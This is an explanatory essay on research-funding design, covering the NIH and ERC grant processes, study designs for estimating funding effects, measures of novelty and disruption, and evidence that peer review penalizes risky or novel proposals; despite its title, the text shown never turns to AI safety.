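# How Funding Structures Affect Scientific Diversity and Risk-Taking, and What Applies to AI Safety

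## How research money is allocated and how its effects are studied

Metascience is the study of how scientists organize their work, who pays for it, and how the terms of payment affect what they find. Much of the field concerns grants, which Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe as upfront payments for research whose results nobody can specify in advance. Prizes reward existing results, and contracts specify what the researcher must deliver. Because a grant does neither, funders exert most of their influence by choosing whom to fund and on what terms.

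The modern system of project grants dates from 1946, when the US Public Health Service took over expiring wartime contracts for medical research and turned them into grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), with sixteen committees of scientists to review applications. The US National Science Foundation, founded in 1950, also adopted grants for projects that researchers propose themselves, and the European Union set up the European Research Council along similar lines in 2007. Scientists have long complained that peer review, in which researchers score one another's proposals, steers money towards safe and familiar work. Economists have only recently gathered much evidence on whether it does, and on whether other ways of paying for research work better.

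### The grant cycle

Suppose a biologist wants five years of funding to test an idea about how damaged nerve cells repair themselves. In the United States, the obvious place to apply is NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its standard project grant, the R01, pays for research that the applicant describes in advance.

The process starts with a call for proposals. Most NIH calls are broad and let the applicant choose the research question, though the agency also issues narrower requests on topics it thinks are neglected. The biologist writes a plan, and NIH sends it to one of roughly 200 review committees, known as study sections. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), at least three members write critiques, and each gives the work a preliminary score for its likely impact, from 1 (the best) to 9.

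The committee then meets and normally discusses only the better-scoring half of the applications. Afterwards, every voting member enters a final score, including those who didn't work on the written critiques. NIH averages these scores and multiplies by ten, so the final score runs from 10 to 90, according to a University of Arizona guide for applicants. Many applications also get a percentile, which ranks them against everything the same committee reviewed at its last three meetings (*Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NINDS, NIH's neurology institute). A percentile of 12 means that roughly 12 percent of those applications scored better.

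The number of applications has begun to strain this procedure. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 applications under review for the January 2027 round alone. For now, most committees discuss only 30 to 35 percent of their applications. The middle third are not discussed but can still be funded.

An advisory council of scientists and members of the public gives a second review. Program officers, the NIH employees who manage the grants, then draw up a funding plan, and the institute's director decides. This decision used to be nearly mechanical. Li and Agha, in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, report that NIH generally funded applications in percentile order until the money ran out. About half of its institutes set a "payline", a cutoff score or percentile, and expected to fund applications at or below it (lower is better),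 with exceptions in both directions. NIH ended its reliance on paylines from January 2026 (NIH, 2025). Directors now weigh the reviews together with the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic spread of money. The agency acknowledges that applicants may find it harder to judge their chances from a score, but adds that many institutes already worked this way (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 it proposed going further by telling applicants and program officers only whether a proposal fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the half that reviewers did not discuss.

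NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the success rate for R01s and equivalent grants at 13.0 percent in 2025, down from 21.6 percent in 2023, with an average award of about $664,000. The budget had not shrunk. Applications rose by 12 percent between 2024 and 2025 while awards fell by 22 percent. NIH thinks this is partly because it paid more grants in full at the start instead of year by year, which left less money for new projects. Changing when grants are paid can therefore make competition much harsher, even if nobody intends it. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, estimates that grants paid in full at the start made up 25 percent of new and renewed research project grants in 2025, up from 10 percent the year before.

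If our biologist is among the 13 percent, the money lasts three to five years. Before it runs out, the biologist can compete to renew the grant for another term. Azoulay and Li note that most US life-science laboratories depend on such renewals, so a researcher has reason to think about the next review from the first day of the grant.

### What a funder can change

Funders can choose how to carry out nearly every step in this cycle, including how to combine reviewers' opinions. If they average scores, with 1 as the best, a proposal scored 1, 1 and 7 averages 3 and loses to one with three scores of 2, even though two reviewers thought it outstanding. It could win if each reviewer had a golden ticket, which lets a reviewer get one proposal funded whatever the others think. Azoulay and Li point out that venture capital firms often back young companies on the word of a single partner, and move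 to majority votes or consensus for larger investments in mature ones. A funder can also let a program officer decide, or draw lots among the proposals that reviewers have judged fundable (partial randomization).

An investigator award gives a researcher money for several years with freedom to choose and change projects, so reviewers judge the researcher's record and promise rather than the merits of a proposal. The length and size of the award also matter, as does the strictness of renewal. Five years with a lenient review at the end is a different offer from five years with a count of publications. Grants also differ in speed. A fast grant has a short application and a decision within days or weeks, whereas the wait at NIH has recently grown longer.

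Funding systems also differ in how many laboratories receive money and how many funders provide it. A fixed budget can support a few large laboratories or many small ones, and Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues set out a case for each in *Alternative Models of Research Funding*. In June 2026 NIH (2026) asked for comments on capping the number of project grants that one researcher may lead at a time. The number of funders is harder for any single agency to control, but it may matter as much. Azoulay and Li cite Alzheimer's disease, where for many years NIH mainly funded research on the hypothesis that a protein fragment called beta-amyloid causes the illness, at the expense of rival explanations. Drugs based on the hypothesis failed repeatedly. When a field has several independent funders, it is more likely that at least one will support rival explanations.

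### Why a funder might want more risk than a scientist does

Risk here means uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. The basic argument for funders to accept more of it is that at least one success can be likely across many projects, even when each is unlikely to succeed. Azoulay and Li imagine 200,000 independent projects, each costing $1 million and each with a 0.001 percent chance of leading to a cure for cancer. (Their chapter mistakenly prints 0.00001 percent, but their result requires 0.001 percent.) Any one project will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200,000, or about 86 percent. Most people would think that chance worth $200 billion, though hardly anyone would put $1 million into a single project.

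A scientist holds only one or two of these projects and so cannot spread the risk across many. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) point out in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that when a grant produces nothing and the renewal fails, the laboratory may close, its staff may lose their jobs and its head's career may end. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) add in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that many American researchers hold "soft money" posts and must raise their own salaries from grants. A negative result can save other laboratories years of work, but the scientist who produced it is rarely rewarded. A funder that cares about the whole field should count the work saved. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans concluded from biomedical and chemical papers that researchers pass up most high-risk opportunities but still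 take more risk than they would if they cared only about citations, and that prize winners take more than their colleagues.

A funder's advantage in spreading risk across many projects depends heavily on whether their outcomes are independent. If 100 projects each have a 10 percent chance of success and their outcomes are unrelated, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 in 38,000. If all 100 depend on one hypothesis and succeed or fail together, that chance is 90 percent, the same as for a single project. Franzoni and Veugelers warn that funders can seldom tell how closely the outcomes of different lines of research are linked. They also note that panels usually judge proposals one by one, so nobody evaluates the portfolio as a whole. A small foundation with ten grants in one narrow area has much less of this advantage than NIH has.

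There are other reasons to be cautious about rewarding risk. Many risky proposals have no prospect of a breakthrough, so a funder that rewards risk for its own sake will fund many failures. A project can also be valuable without being risky. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the Human Genome Project, which looked very likely to succeed when it began. Researchers may be overconfident about their own ideas, and a funder that accepted their estimates would then support too many projects that are unlikely to succeed. Public agencies also answer to politicians, who may not tolerate a run of failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt find that NIH renews risky grants less often, but they allow that part of this penalty may be deserved.

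The kind of risk a funder takes on also matters. Cancer immunotherapy carried scientific risk, since nobody knew whether a treatment could attack tumours and spare healthy tissue. The race to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s carried little scientific risk, but considerable risk in execution and a high risk that a rival would finish first. The portfolio argument applies well to scientific risk but poorly to the risk of losing a race, because society gets the insulin whoever wins.

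### Selection effects and treatment effects

Judging whether a different funding design works requires knowing what would have happened without it, which most of the evidence has trouble establishing. Suppose a foundation gives fifty biologists generous investigator awards. Over the next five years they publish an average of six highly cited papers each, while the applicants it turned down publish three. The foundation announces that its awards double a scientist's output of important work, but this comparison doesn't show how many such papers the winners would have published without the awards.

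But it chose those fifty because they were good. Suppose that without the award they would have published five such papers each. Then the difference of three papers splits as follows:

6 − 3 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 3)

Suppose a foundation's grantees publish six papers each, the applicants it rejected publish three, and the grantees would have published five without the grant. Of the three-paper difference, one paper is the treatment effect, which the money caused. The other two are a selection effect, which comes from whom the foundation picked. Nobody observes how many papers the grantees would have published without the grant, so every research design in this field is a way of estimating that number.

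Finding researchers who will do bold work and continuing to fund them may be a good use of money. But if the award's benefit came from this selection, another funder that offered the same generous terms to different people would see little of it.

### The research designs

In a matched comparison, researchers find unfunded scientists, or scientists on ordinary grants, who resemble the winners in field, career stage and past publications, and use their later output to estimate what the winners would have produced without the award. The method needs only data that are fairly easy to collect. Its weakness is that the foundation's panel read the proposals and perhaps met the applicants, so it may have chosen winners for ambition or talent that their publication records don't show.

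Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. Suppose that in the five years before the award, the fifty winners had published four highly cited papers each and the rejected applicants two. After the award, the winners rose by two, to six, and the rejected applicants by one, to three, so the estimated treatment effect is one paper. This comparison removes fixed differences between the groups. It assumes that both groups would have risen by the same amount without the award, which is false if the panel was good at picking people whose output was about to rise faster anyway.

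Applicants in the comparison group can also change their behavior after being rejected. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of the European Research Council by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, which found that applicants with a record of highly novel work were less likely to be selected. It also found a positive treatment effect on novelty among early-career winners. Part of that effect arose because rejected applicants cut back on novel research, apparently to prepare a safer proposal for the next round. The estimate correctly measured the gap between the groups, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the grants made the winners bolder.

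A regression discontinuity study compares applicants who just made the funding cutoff with those who just missed it. Differences between such close scores are mostly luck, so the two groups should be alike in everything except the money. One such study, which Gigerenzer and colleagues cite, found that narrow winners later received more than twice as much funding as narrow losers, partly because the losers stopped applying. The method is convincing for applicants near the cutoff but gives no information about those far above it. It also requires both a cutoff and the scores, so NIH's recent changes remove one of the better sources of evidence on the agency. In *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, Marcum (2026) asks NIH to publish the scores of all applications, funded and unfunded, so that outsiders can check whether it supports a wide range of ideas.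 Even NIH staff see only average scores for past applications, because the agency destroys the individual scores to protect reviewers.

In a survey experiment, researchers describe a hypothetical grant or proposal to scientists, vary its features at random and ask what they would do. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) varied the length and size of grants, and *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) varied the spread of reviewers' scores. Random variation makes it clear which features cause the answers to change, but scientists might act differently when their choices have real consequences for them.

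A randomized trial assigns real awards, or real rules for making them, at random. Azoulay and Li favour this approach and suggest a version that funders might tolerate, in which they first screen out weak applications and then randomize among the rest. Few funders have done so. Results take years to appear, and breakthroughs are so rare that a trial has to be very large. If one grant in a hundred leads to a breakthrough and a new design raises that to two in a hundred, a trial would need about 2,300 grants in each arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. The two arms would take up more than four-fifths of the 5,471 R01-equivalent grants that NIH awarded in 2025. Studies therefore tend to count more common outcomes, such as highly cited papers.

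Even a perfect trial on individuals can mislead about how funding affects a field. If two laboratories have the same idea and only one gets a grant, the funded one publishes first and looks far more productive, even though the discovery might have come only a few months later without the grant. Azoulay and Li recommend comparing whole fields instead, for example by comparing the number of new clinical trials in diabetes, which a funder has supported, with the number in similar diseases it has not.

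## Measuring risk, novelty and diversity in research

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a grant program makes research riskier or more varied. Most infer risk and variety from published papers, using their keywords, references, wording or later citations, and the choice among these can lead to quite different conclusions about the same program.

### Kinds of risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt, drawing on work by the economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, distinguish scientific (or technical) risk, execution risk, the competitive risk that a rival finishes first, and career risk, the chance that colleagues reject or ignore the work. Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who promoted handwashing, took little technical risk but high career risk, because his evidence contradicted accepted medical opinion.

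One project can involve several of these. *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* (Franzoni and Stephan, 2021) uses the example of IceCube, a detector in the ice at the South Pole that observes neutrinos, particles that pass through almost all matter. The physicists needed ice without bubbles and expected to find it about 500 metres down, but it was about 1,000 metres deeper. Even a working detector might have recorded nothing if neutrinos from distant objects had been too rare. But the sensors they had put in the shallow ice turned out to be very good at detecting supernovae (exploding stars). The project's publications alone give little indication of how close it came to failing.

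Novelty differs from risk. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, most doctors blamed stress and acid. The idea was very new but easy to test. Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. James Allison's work on cancer immunotherapy was less novel but riskier. He had studied the same immune molecule for years and kept trying to turn it into a treatment when clinicians were sceptical and drug companies uninterested. Franzoni and Stephan point out that measures of novelty would not have captured this risk.

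Distinguishing risk from novelty can change a study's conclusion. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH renewed risky grants less often but novel ones more often, so a researcher who used novelty to measure risk would have wrongly concluded that NIH favored risky grants.

### Novelty from keywords and cited journals

The simplest measure of novelty is the average age of a paper's keywords. It suits biomedicine because indexers at the US National Library of Medicine label each paper with an average of about twelve Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), from a standard list of over 29,000 terms. If a paper from 2000 has three keywords that first appeared in 1960, 1990 and 1998, their ages are 40, 10 and 2 years, and the average is about 17. A lower average suggests newer ideas. Franzoni and Stephan advise using the measure within a single domain. Anatomists will have older keywords than geneticists,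 however original their work is.

Researchers can also apply keyword measures to proposals, including rejected ones. Franzoni and Veugelers describe two studies that count a proposal as novel if it contains a concept that entered the MeSH list only after the proposal's date. This measure works only in hindsight, and an idea that never caught on may never get a keyword.

Other measures count new combinations of existing ideas. Azoulay and Greenblatt calculate the share of keyword pairs in a grant's papers that first appeared together in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. A paper with twelve keywords has 66 pairs, so if six of those pairs were new, it would score 9 percent.

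Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced a widely used measure in 2013 that relies on the journals a paper cites. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, set out how it works. For each pair of journals, count how often the two appear together in the reference lists of one year's papers. Then shuffle the citations among papers ten times and count again, to see how often the pair would turn up by chance. The score for the pair is

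z = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of shuffled counts

If two journals appear together 40 times, compared with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 in the shuffled data, their z-score is −3, which means the pair is unusual. A paper's novelty score is the 10th percentile of its pairs' z-scores, and its conventionality score is the median. Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with mostly conventional references and a few unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited. In their data, 9.1 percent of such papers from the 1990s reached the top 5 percent by citations. Ke and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger database and got 7.9 percent, well above the 5 percent expected by chance.

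Wang, Veugelers and Stephan measure a paper's novelty using only the pairs of journals it cites that no earlier paper had cited together. As Franzoni and Stephan explain, the three took papers from 2001 and checked each pair against the previous 20 years. A new pair counts for more if the two journals have been cited alongside few of the same journals. A paper's score is the sum over its new pairs, and 89 percent of papers score zero.

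Some studies therefore define "novel" much more strictly than others. Only 11 percent of papers have any novelty by Wang and colleagues' method, while about 38 percent of the papers from 1990 to 2019 in Ke and colleagues' data count as highly novel by Uzzi's. Both methods are based on the journals a paper cites, not its content, so a biologist's completely new idea will look conventional if the paper cites the usual journals, and a stray reference to an economics journal may make a biology paper look original.

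### Novelty from text

Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, looked at the wording of papers instead. They searched the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers published between 1901 and 2023 for words, phrases and combinations of either that had never appeared before. The word "transistor", for example, first appeared in a 1948 physics paper, and over 128,000 later papers used it. They also represented each abstract as a list of numbers and measured its distance from that of the most similar paper of the previous five years.

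To check these measures, the researchers matched 584 papers that had contributed to Nobel Prizes with other papers from the same journal, year and subfield. Among measures available at publication, the number of new phrases best identified the papers that had contributed to a prize. The two journal-based measures did not distinguish the two groups once the researchers controlled for things like text length and the number of references, and neither did their own measure of distance from earlier papers. The new phrases also seem to capture the prize-winning contributions, since 92 percent of those in the Nobel papers appear in the official documents about the prizes.

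This is good evidence that text captures important new ideas better than cited journals do. It is weaker evidence about novelty in general, because Nobel committees choose ideas that succeeded. Arts and colleagues also drop any word or phrase that appears only once in the database. This removes typing errors but also new ideas that nobody took up, which matter a great deal to a funder interested in failure. Their method missed the papers behind the 2004 chemistry prize, on how cells break down proteins. Long abstracts also need careful handling, because the average paper contains 816 different word pairs, so 61 percent of papers have at least one new pair.

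The text measures correlate only weakly with the journal-based ones. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) concludes that no generally recognized method works across disciplines except peer review. This makes it hard to test whether peer reviewers are biased against novelty, because the test needs a measure that doesn't depend on their judgment.

### The disruption index

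The disruption index, or CD index, measures whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. It sorts later papers into three groups, usually over five years. N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R the number that cite its references but not the paper. Then

CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

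*How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (Yang, 2026) gives an example with counts of 3, 2 and 1, for which the index is (3 − 2)/6, or about 0.17. The index is 1 when later researchers cite the paper and ignore its references, and −1 when everyone who cites the paper also cites at least one of its references.

The index depends heavily on how often other papers cite the paper's references. Suppose 80 later papers cite a paper but not its references, and 20 cite both. If another 100 papers cite only the references, the index is 60/200, or 0.30. If 2,000 instead of 100 papers cite only the references, the index falls to 60/2,100, or 0.03, even though citations to the paper itself are the same. Some researchers therefore leave these papers (N_R) out of the formula, which gives 0.60 in both cases.

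Missing data cause a more serious problem. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science had become steadily less disruptive over several decades. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argued that the decline came from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the original charts, although they remained in the analysis. In a second database, 97 percent of papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and found that 93 did have references. Records without references became rarer over time, so better record-keeping could look like declining disruption.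 When Holst and colleagues removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied using their critics' preferred database and leaving out every paper without references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the items in the critics' sample that they could match to other databases were not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides.

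*Nature* published both sides on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. By then the critics claimed in their title only that data artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, as quoted in the title of the response by Park, Leahey and Funk (2026). Some decline seems to remain after bad records are removed. Its size is less certain, and statistical significance is of little help because even trivial changes are significant in samples of over 20 million papers.

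Grant evaluators usually compare papers from the same years, so missing references matter more to them than the long-run trend. Azoulay and Greenblatt score each grant by its most disruptive paper, so one faulty record could put an unremarkable grant near the top. As a check, they also tried the average across papers. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) warns that the disruption index has several equally defensible versions, which may give different results. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, propose testing whether each version finds papers independently verified as disruptive, and whether it does so better than a plain citation count. They found substantial limitations in several of the best-known versions.

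### Hits, flops and changes of direction

If risk means uncertain results, riskier projects should have more widely spread results. Azoulay and Greenblatt rank each of a grant's papers by citations against others of the same age, then score the grant by subtracting its lowest percentile from its highest. A grant with papers at the 98th, 60th and 5th percentiles scores 93, while one with papers at the 98th, 97th and 95th scores 3. Other studies, including the best-known study of Howard Hughes investigators, count hits and flops separately.

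This kind of spread grows with the number of papers, even if risk stays the same. If percentiles were drawn at random, the expected spread would be 33 points for a grant with two papers and 78 points for a grant with eight. Comparisons should therefore adjust for the number of papers, as some of Azoulay and Greenblatt's do.

Publication data also miss the worst failures, because many failed experiments are never published. Azoulay and Greenblatt acknowledge this, and they had to exclude grants that produced no publications because most of their measures would have been undefined. A program could therefore look quite safe even if a third of its projects produced nothing, as long as the rest all published respectable papers.

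Risk also depends on who does the work. Azoulay and Greenblatt measure "pivoting" as the share of keyword pairs in a grant's papers that the researcher had not used in the previous five years. A similar measure, "standing out", is the share that no other grant in the same institute and review committee used that year. Moving to a new subject seems risky. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a finding by Hill and colleagues that the impact of papers falls steeply the further their authors move from their earlier work. But persistence can be risky too, as it was for Allison, even though it would score as safe on a measure of pivoting.

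A program can look risky on one measure and safe on another. For example, a program might pay cancer researchers to spend seven years on an old hypothesis that most of their colleagues have abandoned. Most of the projects would probably fail and one might transform treatment, but the program would score low on novelty and pivoting. Another program might pay physicists to move into biology and apply an imaging method that already works well. It would score high on pivoting because nearly every keyword pair would be new to them, yet almost all of them would publish solid, moderately cited papers. Azoulay and Greenblatt found only low correlations among their four measures of risk, so such disagreements are likely in practice.

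### Why the citation window matters

Citation measures also depend on how long the evaluator waits. Suppose a conventional paper gets ten citations a year for five years and two a year after that, while a novel paper gets two a year for five years and then twelve. The conventional paper leads by 30 citations to 6 after three years, but the novel one leads by 130 to 70 after fifteen.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found a pattern like this in real papers. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1 percent by citations in the short run, but more likely in the long run. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors, and more of their citations came from other fields. Researchers in those fields may take years to find the work, and researchers in the paper's own field may resist it at first.

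An evaluation that stops after three years will therefore tend to favour programs that fund conventional work. At that point, evaluators also cannot distinguish a failed paper from one whose readers have not found it yet. Waiting longer helps, but by then the funder may have changed or closed the program.

### Topic diversity

A program can fund many risky projects that all test the same idea, so diversity needs its own measure. The usual choice is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of each topic:

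H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four topics each receive 25 percent of the money, H is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by H gives the effective number of topics, which is 4 here. If the shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, H is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52, and the effective number is about 1.9, so the money is about as concentrated as if it were split equally between two topics.

The result depends on how the evaluator groups projects into topics. Suppose an Alzheimer's funder divides its money equally among four projects, three of which test versions of the amyloid hypothesis. If the evaluator treats each project as a separate topic, the effective number of topics is four. If the evaluator groups the three amyloid projects together, the shares are 75 and 25 percent and the effective number falls to 1.6. The second figure is more useful to someone worried that the whole field will fail at once.

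Program size also limits the number of effective topics, since a foundation with five single-topic grants can have at most five. A narrow program may still make its field more diverse if it supports a topic that everyone else neglects. The same formula can measure funding concentration, using each recipient's or funder's share in place of each topic's.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluator should say which kind of risk the program was meant to encourage, and choose the measures before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to try several measures and publish only the most favorable one. The evaluator should report the whole distribution of citations for the program and its comparison group after, say, three, five and ten years, along with the number of papers per grant. They should also state how many projects published nothing and how they treated papers without recorded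 references. To show diversity, they should report topic shares for the program and for its field, under both a broad and a fine classification.

None of this shows how risky a project looked when the funder chose it. Franzoni and Stephan suggest asking reviewers to estimate, for each possible outcome, the probability that the method will work, the probability that the outcome will then appear, and its value to science and society from 0 to 100. A project with estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 90 has the same expected value, 9, as one with estimates of 0.9, 1 and 10. The second is far safer but could never achieve as much, so the evaluator needs all three numbers and not just their product. The funder could later compare these forecasts with what happened, even for projects that led to no publications. Franzoni and Stephan admit that the method is laborious and that nobody knows whether it would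 be worth the effort. A funder could begin by trying it on a random sample of its proposals.

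## Whether peer review disfavors risky and novel work

The ideal test of whether peer review penalizes risk would compare accepted and rejected proposals that differ only in risk. Outsiders can't run this test on NIH because it doesn't release rejected proposals, so Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at which already-funded grants NIH renewed.

### Renewals at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt's data cover 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. A cycle is the period of R01 or equivalent funding that follows one competitive review. NIH renewed 45.2 percent of these cycles. Azoulay and Greenblatt scored each cycle for risk using the papers it produced, then used a regression to compare renewal rates among researchers of similar age, citation record and previous NIH funding, whose grants belonged to the same institute and review committee.

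NIH renewed the riskiest grants less often than the safest. This held for each of the four measures of risk described earlier: citation spread, disruption, pivoting away from one's previous work, and standing out from other grants in the same committee.

| Measure of risk | Renewal gap between safest and riskiest grants | Gap after adjusting for the researcher's publications |
| --- | --- | --- |
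| Spread of citations | 9.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Disruption | 11.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Pivoting | 6.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Standing out | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

A gap of 9.5 percentage points is about a fifth of the average chance of renewal. The penalty appears across NIH's institutes and stayed fairly stable over time. But these gaps are between grants at the extremes of risk, and risk poorly predicts whether a typical grant will be renewed. The average citation spread was 46.7 points for renewed grants and 47.4 for those NIH didn't renew.

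The last column of the table adjusts for how many papers the researcher published during the grant and how prestigious the journals were. It isn't obvious whether to make this adjustment. Without it, some of the gap may reflect weaker researchers who publish less and also happen to score as risky. But the adjustment also hides any penalty that works through output. If NIH declines to renew a risky project because it yielded three papers instead of eight, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study set out to measure. Azoulay and Greenblatt report both versions and describe their results as associations, without claiming that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

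The result for disruption is weaker than it looks, because most of the gap comes from the least disruptive grants, which NIH renewed 8.9 percentage points more often than those in the middle. It renewed the most disruptive grants only 2.2 points less often than the middle group, and slightly more often after the adjustment for publications. The least disruptive group is also small, because it contains only grants whose most disruptive paper ranked in the bottom tenth of all biomedical papers that year. This is decent evidence that NIH favors work that builds closely on existing research, but little evidence that it penalizes the most disruptive work.

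A more general problem is that all four measures describe what a grant produced, while the question is what the researcher set out to do. A safe project that went badly might yield one well-cited paper and several that nobody read, and it would score as risky. Reviewers who turned down its renewal would have been reacting to poor results. Azoulay and Greenblatt have to assume that a researcher who took risks in one cycle was proposing to take them in the next. They could partly check this for pivoting, because NIH publishes the abstracts of funded proposals. Researchers who changed direction faced about the same penalty even when their original proposal had announced the change.

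They also think their estimates understate the penalty, because the first review may already have removed the riskiest projects. That is plausible, but it assumes that first reviews also penalize risk, which nobody can confirm from funded grants alone. In a 2023 essay for the think tank Brookings, Azoulay proposed that NIH use its application records to check whether first reviews penalize risk.

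The data also don't distinguish researchers whom NIH turned down from those who never sought renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt expect that most grantees applied. In 2015, 34.5 percent of renewal applications succeeded, and NIH renewed 35.9 percent of the grants in their sample. If half the grantees had not applied, the renewal rate in the sample should have been much lower. But researchers can reapply after a rejection. If every applicant had been willing to try twice, with a 34.5 percent chance each time, 57 percent would have succeeded, and a renewal rate of 35.9 percent would mean that only about 63 percent of grantees had applied. Some of those who didn't apply may have expected reviewers to dislike risky work, in which case peer review still deterred them. But a researcher who has moved to a new subject may prefer to apply for a new grant, and the study would count this as a penalty for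 pivoting.

NIH renewed novel grants more often than conventional ones, by a margin about as large as the penalty for risk. Accounting for novelty hardly changed that penalty.

### An experiment with proposals

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped Harvard Medical School run a grant competition, which let them study losing proposals as well as winning ones. The school offered seed money for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease and received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or how anyone else had scored it. To measure novelty, a librarian labeled the proposals with MeSH keywords, and the researchers counted what share of each proposal's keyword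 pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

Boudreau and colleagues estimated that, other things equal, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. This is a large difference, since scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. It came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that an increase in novelty of one standard deviation lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

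The experiment is less conclusive about novelty than its design suggests. Random assignment ensured that harsh reviewers did not systematically receive the novel proposals, but novelty itself was not random. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had to adjust for each proposal's topic, length and references and for its author's publication record. They had this information only for some of the university's own applicants, so the adjusted analysis used only 689 of the 2,130 scores. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores came from roughly 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth may have contained only about ten. They also acknowledge that highly novel proposals may actually have been less promising on average.

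*Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* (2022) came closer to varying risk itself. Reviewers read mock comments from a proposal's primary reviewers, which varied in the level and source of the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did. But the experiment only measured how reviewers react once a colleague has pointed out a risk. They might be less severe, or miss the risk, when reading the proposal for themselves.

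### Funders that ask for bold research

If reviewers avoid novel work only because funders expect safe choices, they should stop when a funder asks for bold work. The European Research Council (ERC) asked for such work from the start and reminded its panels that its mission was "high risk/high gain". *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025) examined whether the panels followed this advice between 2007 and 2013.

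An earlier version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), describes a sample of 10,036 applications. Veugelers and her coauthors analyzed about 8,700 of them after excluding applicants who had published nothing in the previous five years. They classified an applicant as highly novel if at least one paper from those years ranked in the top 1 percent of its field for new and unusual pairings of cited journals. About one applicant in seven met this standard.

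Simple success rates show no strong overall bias against these applicants. The penalty appears once the researchers adjust for the applicant's number of papers, country, career stage and field. It probably doesn't show up in the simple rates because prolific researchers are more likely both to have at least one very novel paper and to win funding.

The estimates imply that an applicant who would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of funding, roughly the ERC's average, would have about a 7 percent chance with a highly novel record. A strong citation record raised the chance of funding but did not remove the penalty for novelty. If applicants with neither a highly cited nor a highly novel paper had a 10 percent chance, those with only a highly cited paper would have about 20 percent, and those with both would have about 15 percent.

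Veugelers and colleagues expected the penalty to be larger in the first stage, when panels had to get through 100 to 200 applications quickly and probably relied on publication records. They found similar penalties in both stages, although reviewers in the second stage had full proposals and reports from outside experts. Hasty reading of CVs is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the published version, the penalty is larger for early-career applicants and for those outside top host institutions.

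Early-career applicants who lost in the second stage then cut back on highly novel work, while the winners did slightly more of it. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously interpret the losers' change as a "lesson learned" that novelty isn't rewarded. If they are right, peer review discourages novel research well beyond the proposals it rejects. But the losers had also missed out on grants of up to €2 million, and some may have lacked the money to try anything unfamiliar. Publication records can't distinguish between these explanations.

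Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that the difference in success rates was slight and that unusual journal pairings capture only one kind of novelty. She suspects that many of these applicants worked across disciplines and that the ERC needed more than one specialist panel to judge them. The ERC has since dropped feasibility as a criterion in the first step, because its scientific council thought it worked against high-risk projects. Leptin is right that the study is limited, since the researchers never saw the proposals, and someone with a novel record can submit a conventional plan. But the difference isn't so slight for applicants, because three percentage points is almost a third of a 10 percent chance.

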